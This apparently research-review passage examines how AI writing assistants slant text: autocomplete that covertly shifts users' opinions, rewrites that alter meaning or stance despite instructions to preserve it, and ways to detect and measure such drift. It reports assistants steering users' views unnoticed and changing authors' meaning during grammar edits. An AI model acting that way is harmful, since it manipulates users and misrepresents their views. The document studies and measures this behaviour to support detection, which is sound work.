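In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether visual aids in software could help readers notice slanted words even after the aids were removed. They randomly assigned 214 Americans to one of six aids or to a control group without one. Participants first read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with any assigned aid on screen. The researchers then removed the aids and asked participants to click on the biased words in six new statements about abortion.

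Three researchers experienced in bias annotation had already marked the biased words. They scored each participant against this standard in two ways. F1 combines precision (the share of clicked words that were on the experts' list) with recall (the share of the experts' words that the participant clicked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The other measure was d-prime, applied here to single words instead of edits.

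| Aid during the first phase | Mean F1 | Mean d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| Biased words highlighted in the text | 0.510 | 1.28 |
| Gauge showing the share of biased words, labelled low, medium or high | 0.526 | 1.20 |
| Trust score, shown as shields | 0.488 | 1.17 |
| Share of positive, negative and neutral sentiment | 0.474 | 1.08 |
| Political leaning of the outlet | 0.446 | 1.00 |
| No aid | 0.427 | 0.96 |
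| Bar showing the share of biased words, without labels | 0.430 | 0.94 |

Across all groups, 76% of the words participants clicked were on the experts' list, but participants found only 32% of the words on that list. Untrained readers mostly erred by missing slanted words, as did the language models that judged scientific claims.

After adjustment for differences between participants and statements, only the highlights and the gauge significantly improved F1, each by 0.067, and only the highlights significantly improved d-prime, by 0.25. Hinterreiter and colleagues suggest that people learned what biased wording looks like from the highlights, but mainly learned how much to mark from the gauge. Their explanation for the gauge is uncertain, because the gauge group's average d-prime was also well above the control group's, and with about 30 people per group the study could easily have missed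 a real improvement. People who used the bar, which gave the same percentage as the gauge but had no labels, rated statements as less biased than the control group did, perhaps because they did not realize that a figure such as 40% was high.

Readers' political views affected detection at least as much as the aids did. Both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement agreed with their own views. Liberals still rated such statements as more biased overall, so they may have sensed the slant without being able to locate it. The sample leaned liberal, so the result for conservatives is less certain.

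Readers also tended to treat emotional language as biased. Their ratings of emotion and bias correlated at 0.71, and seeing a breakdown of sentiment didn't help them detect bias.

As described earlier, disagreement among the three researchers weakens the expert standard. Their alpha was 0.47. All three marked 119 words, and two of them marked another 97, which the team settled by discussion. A participant who agreed with the third researcher about those 97 words could lose points. The highlights also came from the experts' labels, so automatic highlights would be only as accurate as the detector that produced them.

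### Writers who don't notice a slant

People who use a writing assistant read its words while thinking about their own argument, which may make slant harder to notice. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

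In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. Afterwards, these writers' opinions were nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than those of people who wrote alone, on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less.

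The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of writers who accepted no suggestions. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because these writers chose to refuse the suggestions and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. GPT-4 generated text arguing one side of a question about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Participants' opinions again moved towards that side, while the control group's did not.

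Few writers noticed the assistant's bias. According to the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who had the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and told others about it afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in their views, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American.

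Warnings about AI have worked in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which warning people that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party made it less persuasive on economic policy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that stressing how often an AI was wrong made people less likely to follow its mistakes in a medical task. In both experiments, the advice or arguments plainly came from a machine. Autocomplete suggestions may be harder to discount because they are mixed with the writer's own words, though the *Science Advances* experiments weren't designed to find the mechanism.

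These results concern suggestions that appear during writing, not edits to a finished draft. The suggestions also contained explicit arguments, such as the claim that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment, whereas a value-laden edit changes the tone but not the argument. Someone checking a polished draft can compare it with the original and has usually already decided what to say, so they may be harder to influence. But if most writers consider a one-sided argument balanced, a tester shouldn't assume that they will object to a loaded word like "axe".

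### Whose judgement the labels record

The disagreements described above allow two views of what makes an edit value-laden. On the first view, slant depends on how typical readers take the wording. "Axe" is harsher than "end" because most English speakers take it that way, and someone who doesn't is an unusual reader. Disagreement is then mostly noise, which a majority vote removes. BABE follows this approach, since its annotators had to put their own politics aside and the majority's answer became the label. The visual-aid experiment gives this view some support, because untrained readers' ratings of a statement generally rose with the share of words the experts had marked.

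On the second view, an edit is slanted relative to a community or to the author, so a label is incomplete without a note of whose judgement it is. Wessel and colleagues cite earlier research in which annotators' disagreements often reflected real ambiguity, and their politics and background predicted their answers. They also cite a study of hate speech in which the same texts produced fundamentally different datasets depending on whether annotators gave their own opinions or applied a prescribed standard. Ordinary readers preferred GPT-4's neutral rewrites to those of Wikipedia's editors, which likewise suggests that the two groups use the word "neutral" differently.

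Even the first view requires deciding who the typical reader is. *Voices in a Crowd* (2024) reports that 44.3% of MBIC's annotators were left-leaning and 26.7% right-leaning, with the rest in the centre. Suppose an assistant changes "the council's spending on the library" to "the council's investment in the library", and that 30% of left-leaning readers and 80% of right-leaning ones consider this slanted. In a panel of 50 left-leaning and 30 right-leaning readers, 39 of the 80 would call it slanted, so the majority label would be "neutral". With 40 of each, 44 would call it slanted and the label would change, even though the percentages within each group stayed the same.

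A tester who takes the first view should recruit enough readers who resemble the text's real audience to make the majority stable, and discard edits that split them evenly. But this removes edits like "investment" and leaves mostly crude ones that any detector can catch. A vote also misses wording that influences readers without seeming slanted to them, like the statements about girls and boys in maths.

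On the second view, the tester keeps such edits, stores each group's votes separately and reports a detector's sensitivity for each group. A detector might catch 60% of the edits that right-leaning readers consider slanted but 35% of the edits that left-leaning readers consider slanted, and a single average would hide the difference. This approach needs more annotators, and the groups can't be made too small, because one person's reaction is weak evidence of how others would react.

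A panel of readers can't tell whether a slanted word added to a polished draft matches the author's own view, but the author can. A reporter who thinks the council acted brutally may welcome "axe", while one who meant to stay neutral has had an opinion put into their article. However, the author is a poor judge of how strangers will read the result, and the autocomplete experiments suggest that someone who has already seen the slanted version may move towards its view.

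The tester can reduce that risk by asking the author first. Before annotators read the BASIL articles, Fan and colleagues had them rate their feelings about each main figure on a five-point scale. Similarly, before seeing any edits, an author could rate the attitude the draft should convey towards the council, the library and the children. One group of readers would then rate the attitude they find in the original, and another group would do the same for the edited version. If the edited version's ratings are further from the author's than the original's are, the edit has changed the judgement in a way the author didn't intend. This method requires new drafts whose authors can answer questions, so it can't use pairs from Wikipedia's history.

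## Shifts that assistants introduce on their own, compared with planted ones

A high score on planted edits helps someone who polishes drafts with an assistant only if the assistant's own edits resemble the planted ones. Weinberg had a similar doubt about planted bugs. Several recent studies have measured how language models change people's opinions and tone when nobody asks for a slant. Most of the shifts they report are very different from a single swapped verb.

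### What models do to a draft

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models revise the same text. The study used 86 opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote for a local newspaper in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student wrote a first draft, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The team then gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments.

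The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive words became 37% to 54% more frequent and negative words 24% to 38% more frequent. The claim in the paper's introduction that both roughly doubled overstates the paper's own figures. The models also used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. These counts don't measure which side the added words favoured, so an essay that gains both praise for the cars and alarm about their dangers may be more emotional without being more one-sided.

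In one before-and-after pair, the student's opening paragraph gave four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, granted that both sides had valid points, and came down in favour. GPT-5 mini kept the four arguments in favour, reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and wrote that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks. "Shows" is a factive verb, like the ones Wikipedia's editors remove, and "careful" implies that the author weighed objections that the new paragraph mostly leaves out. The rewrite keeps the author's position but combines a presupposition, a loaded adjective and several omitted facts, which a tester would plant separately.

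An assistant can change the meaning of a text even when asked to fix its grammar. Another student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison and no longer supports the conclusion. It also dropped "perhaps". Anyone comparing the two versions closely would object to the reversal, and might then overlook the missing hedge.

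It is unclear how typical this example is. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models significantly alter meaning even when they receive expert feedback and an instruction to edit only the grammar. But the feedback covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so it conflicted with that instruction. Grammar edits moved the essays about three times as far with the feedback as without it, measured by the distance between text vectors. Someone who pastes in a draft and asks for grammar corrections is closer to the condition without feedback, where the movement was small. The study's "minimal" condition is also less restrained than its name suggests, because its prompt was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count.

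### Which way the shifts go

A tester knows the direction of a planted edit in advance, but has to discover the direction of the shifts an assistant introduces on its own, which varies from task to task.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve short social media posts on 13 contested topics. Eight of the models were open-weight, and the ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every request included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The team measured opinion with five text encoders. Each encoder compared a post's vector with the average vectors of human-written texts for and against the topic, and the combined result was a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The shift is the rewrite's score minus the original's.

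Google's Gemma 3 12B produced a statistically significant average shift on all six topics for which the models improved existing posts. It moved posts in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models behaved similarly, although a few combinations of model and topic showed no significant shift. The shifts in favour of both Clinton and Trump may reflect a general tendency to make posts sound more positive, but that wouldn't explain the shift against atheism.

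Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how its edits will shift a text. The correlation between the opinions the models expressed and the shifts they introduced was only 0.41. The models spoke favourably of atheism, for instance, but tended to edit posts against it.

In other tasks, models moved writing towards neutrality or towards extremes. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users of the model than among people without access. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 51%, for example. The team assigned access at random, but participants decided how much to use the model, so the 27 heavy users may have cared less about the question to begin with. Heavy users also let the model write much of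 the text, which is different from asking it to polish a finished draft.

Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, found the opposite tendency. They gave a model a proposition, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and one of five stances, and asked for an argument of up to 100 words. The same model then labelled the argument's stance without being told which one had been assigned. Across 112 propositions, the best of nine models, GPT-4.1, recovered the assigned stance 68.6% of the time. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and the newer GPT-5.4 did so for each stance.

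| Assigned stance | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96% | >99% |
| Agree | 60% | 15% |
| Neutral | 80% | 70% |
| Disagree | 17% | 14% |
| Disagree strongly | 90% | 98% |

Most of the errors turned a moderate stance into a strong one on the same side. Someone who mildly supports a fuel tax and asks for the case in its favour may well get a stronger case than they would have made. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer, with more reasoning, raised its overall rate from 59.3% to 77.5%. However, nobody in this experiment wrote a draft, so the model had only a label to preserve. A model editing a mildly worded draft might do better because it can follow the author's wording.

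Summaries are a harder case still, because they have to leave out most of the text. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, studied summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, none newer than the GPT-4 generation. In one example, the human-written summary reported a study's finding that shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. One system's summary described "a growing scandal" and mentioned neither the study nor the species. Several of the larger models framed their summaries more often than people did. But people also framed 31% of their summaries of health and science news and about 53% of those of political news, so a framed summary isn't necessarily abnormal.

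Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four older models summarise news interviews and product reviews. A classifier labelled each text positive, neutral or negative, and the summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. In the interviews, more texts went from negative to neutral than from neutral to negative, while in the reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. Telling Llama 3 8B to avoid altering the sentiment barely changed its rate, which went from 14.5% to 15.2% on reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews.

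The same study checked whether summaries favoured the start of a text. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was clearly more similar to the first third of the original than to the middle third. Those summaries may distort the original's emphasis, but a good summary of a text that opens with its main point would also be more similar to the first third.

### One inserted word compared with a full rewrite

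Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, compared natural and controlled edits directly. In the study, 11 open-weight models judged whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. For the natural edits, a language model rewrote each claim in response to a request a researcher might make, such as to correct the grammar, sound more cautious or convince reviewers. For the controlled edits, the language model inserted a single hedging or "decorative" word and left the rest unchanged.

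The table gives the change in the probability that a model accepted a claim that the evidence did support, averaged over the 11 models.

| Aim of the edit | Whole claim rewritten | One word inserted |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | +0.042 | +0.014 |
| More impressive | −0.025 | −0.005 |

A single hedging word moved the verdicts in the same direction as a full cautious rewrite, but only about a third as far. This may be because the full rewrite hedged more often. In one claim, it put "approximately", "about" and "roughly" before three separate percentages, while the controlled version put "approximately" before only one. The decorative words were a worse imitation. Their average effect was close to zero, with some models' verdicts moving up and others' moving down. In the same claim, the inserted word produced "noteworthy 46.6% of participants", a phrase that no competent assistant would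 write.

A planted word can therefore show the direction of a real rewrite's effect but understate its size. The evidence is indirect, though, because Wu and colleagues measured how the models judged each version of a claim, not whether they noticed a change. It is also reasonable to accept a hedged claim more readily, because a hedged claim is weaker.

### What a planted test leaves out

Tests with planted changes usually insert one change into an otherwise untouched text, whereas in a real rewrite a loaded word may be one of dozens of changes. Abdulhai and colleagues compared word counts before and after revision, using a measure on which 0 means identical counts. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which distorted the essays least, averaged 0.476 for general revisions with feedback.

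A rewrite with several slanted changes gives a detector more chances to catch one, but every harmless change is also a chance for a false alarm. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless edits, as in the earlier worked example, and each rewrite contains 40 harmless edits. The detector will average about two false alarms per rewrite and, if the errors are independent, raise at least one in about 90% of rewrites. A user who sees "stop", "moreover" and "a range of" flagged in every document will probably learn to ignore the flags before one marks a slanted word such as "axe".

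Real rewrites also mix changes of tone with changes of fact. The paragraph about self-driving cars, for example, lost most of its objections and gained the word "careful", and a reader has to deal with both changes at once. A planted set excludes factual edits so that a flag can only refer to a change of tone. In real rewrites, a fact-checking program might catch the factual changes and leave fewer for the detector, or the factual changes might distract from the changes of tone.

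A tester can make planted edits more realistic by taking them from assistants' own rewrites. The tester has an assistant polish a draft, picks one change that seems to alter the judgement, and restores everything else to the original wording. Readers then label the result as they would any other planted edit. For example, the tester could add "A careful assessment shows" to the student's paragraph and leave all the objections in place. The tester could also put the same change in a full rewrite whose other changes readers have judged harmless, to measure how much those changes make it harder to detect.

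Collecting shifts that assistants introduce on their own still favours changes that somebody can spot. If an assistant makes twenty words slightly warmer, the tester may find no single change worth collecting, and readers might reject each one as too weak. Detecting their combined effect needs a different kind of test.

### A drift that shows only in bulk

Suppose a program scores how favourable a text is to the council, from 0 to 1. Harmless polishing moves the score up or down at random, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 0.10. An assistant with a slight bias adds 0.02 to every text's score. In a single draft, that bias is a fifth of the usual random movement. A cut-off that wrongly flags 5.5% of harmless rewrites would flag about 8% of the biased ones, so it would be almost useless to the person who wrote the draft.

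Over 1,000 drafts, most of the random movement cancels out. The standard error of the average is 0.10/√1000, or about 0.003, so an average shift of 0.02 is more than six standard errors from zero. The tester can be confident that the assistant's rewrites score higher, even if they can't identify any single draft that it spoiled. This is how Tsirtsis and colleagues could find significant shifts on many topics even though individual posts varied widely. Their result would justify changing the assistant or its instructions, but a user couldn't use it to decide which word to restore.

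Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. If a model turns mild supporters of a fuel tax into strong supporters and mild opponents into strong opponents, the average opinion may not change. The same can happen if summaries make some interviews gloomier and others more neutral. The tester therefore has to look at each starting opinion separately. An average shift of 0.02 could mean that every draft moved by 0.02 or that one in ten moved by 0.20. In the second case, some edits would be large enough to flag individually.

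Unreliable flags can still be useful for estimating a total. If a detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are known,

share of texts with a value-laden edit = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

The detector from the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.32 and a false-alarm rate of 0.055. If each rewritten draft counts as one edit and the detector flags 82 of 1,000 drafts, the estimated share of drafts that contain a shift is (0.082 − 0.055)/(0.32 − 0.055), or about 10%, plus or minus about six points. This estimate is informative even though most of the 82 flags are false alarms.

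Both rates come from the planted test and may differ for the assistant's own rewrites. If the detector's sensitivity to the assistant's own edits is 0.15 instead of 0.32, the same 82 flags imply that about 28% of the drafts contain a value-laden edit. If its false-alarm rate on real rewrites is 0.08 instead of 0.055, they imply about 1%. Counting more drafts narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct either rate, so unrealistic planted edits can distort the results of an aggregate test as badly as those of a per-edit one.

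Pastorino and Moosavi used a related correction for their summaries. Three GPT models voted on whether each of 15,499 summaries was framed, and experts labelled 320 of them. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries voted "framed" and 16.3% of those voted "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi therefore counted each summary voted "framed" as 0.778 and each one voted "not framed" as 0.163, then averaged these values for each system. If the models voted 60% of a system's summaries "framed", the corrected rate would be 0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163, or 53%.

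More than a fifth of the "framed" votes were wrong by the experts' standard, so the average is more trustworthy than any single label. But the two shares depend on how common framing is, as the share of correct flags did in the earlier example. Applying the same shares to every system pulls all the estimates towards the middle, and even a system that never framed anything would score at least 16.3%. The real differences between systems may therefore be larger than the published ones.

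Small shifts could matter if many people use the same assistant. In the mathematical model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, people repeatedly adjust their opinions after reading each other's edited posts. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, then

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × average shift from one edit

where λ is the weight people keep on their initial opinion and m is the weight that an edit keeps on the author's opinion. With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the multiplier is about 2.9, so a shift of 0.02 becomes nearly 0.06. In simulations on a real Twitter network in which 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts, the multiplier reached 8.9. These are results about a model of opinion, and nobody has yet measured the effect on a live platform.

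### The tools that measure the drift

Averaging removes random error but not consistent error, so an aggregate result depends on what the measuring tool responds to. Each tool in these studies is itself a detector, and none has a measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate for small changes of tone.

The opinion score that Tsirtsis and colleagues used put 86.6% of the human-written Twitter posts on the correct side. That is good evidence that it can tell supporters from opponents, but weaker evidence that it can measure a slight change in one post. If people attacking feminism on Twitter around 2016, when the posts were written, used more insults and slang than people defending it, then removing the insults and slang would make a post look more favourable to feminism, even if its author's opinion still came across clearly. The team did check that instructing a model to take an ideological viewpoint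 moved the scores in the expected direction, so the score responds to opinion, but it could respond to politeness as well. Scoring posts that people had polished without changing the opinion would help separate the two.

Some of the sentiment changes reported in the summary study may be classifier errors. Suppose the classifier labels each text correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. Even if no summary changed the sentiment, the labels for a text and its summary would differ in 18.5% of cases, not far below the 21.86% that Alessa and colleagues report. Errors on a text and its summary are probably related, which would lower the 18.5%. In one published example, a tablet review begins with praise and ends with the disappointed buyer returning the tablet. The classifier labeled the review neutral and its summary, which also ends with the return,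 negative. Many readers would give both the same label.

Liu and colleagues checked their measuring tool against human readers, but only for the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned". Nine annotators read 100 arguments written by GPT-5.4. When the assigned stance was "agree", a majority of annotators read each of the 20 arguments as disagreeing, so the error arose in the writing. When the stance was "disagree", the annotators never read the arguments as strong disagreement but GPT-5.4 consistently did, so the exaggeration arose when the model read them. Without human readers, the team would have blamed the writing for both errors, although one proposition isn't enough to establish how much of the overall drift comes from the model's misreading.

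Abdulhai and colleagues used the distance between text vectors, which hardly reflects changes of judgement. GPT-4o classified the stance of the essays about money, and it may label a balanced-sounding paragraph as neutral even if the author ends by taking a side.

Planted edits are useful even if they are artificial, because they let a researcher test whether a score responds to tone. The researcher can add a known number of loaded words to some texts, make harmless changes of the same size to others, and compare how far the average score moves in each group.

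### When the shift is only polish

People often ask for the changes that these studies count as drift. One of the three requests for improving a post was to make it "more engaging", and livelier wording usually sounds more committed. The students wrote opinion pieces, and an editor of such pieces might well cut "perhaps" and ask for a firmer conclusion. The students' own revisions are also an imperfect standard, because a student who changes little may be either satisfied with the draft or tired of it, and a professional editor would probably have changed more. Abdulhai and colleagues say an assistant should aim for what the author would have written with enough time and effort, which could differ a good deal from the first draft.

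Some researchers' judgements also suggest that most rewrites are acceptable. Wu and colleagues asked four researchers whether 282 edited claims still meant the same as the originals, and the researchers said yes in 81.8% of cases. The figure was lowest, at 74.5%, for rewrites intended to impress reviewers. But the four agreed only weakly on which claims had changed (kappa = 0.25). As with the aggregate tests, they could roughly agree on how common the problem was and still disagree about a particular edit.

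The best evidence against the polish explanation is that Gemma's rewrites shifted opinions mostly in one direction. If an assistant only made posts more forceful, supporters of feminism would sound more supportive and opponents more opposed, and the average shift would be near zero as long as the two groups were the same size. Unless the score reflects politeness, some writers received a weaker version of their opinion, which a request for better writing doesn't explain.

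Whether a single edit is polish depends on the author's own view, as it did for the reporter and "axe". Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education and gets back a post beginning "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The original, the rewrite and the request would be the same whether the user wrote "might" out of modesty or real doubt, so a detector given only those texts cannot determine whether the edit is polish. Asking whether the author is happy with the finished text may not settle it either. In the essay experiment, heavy users of the model said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.
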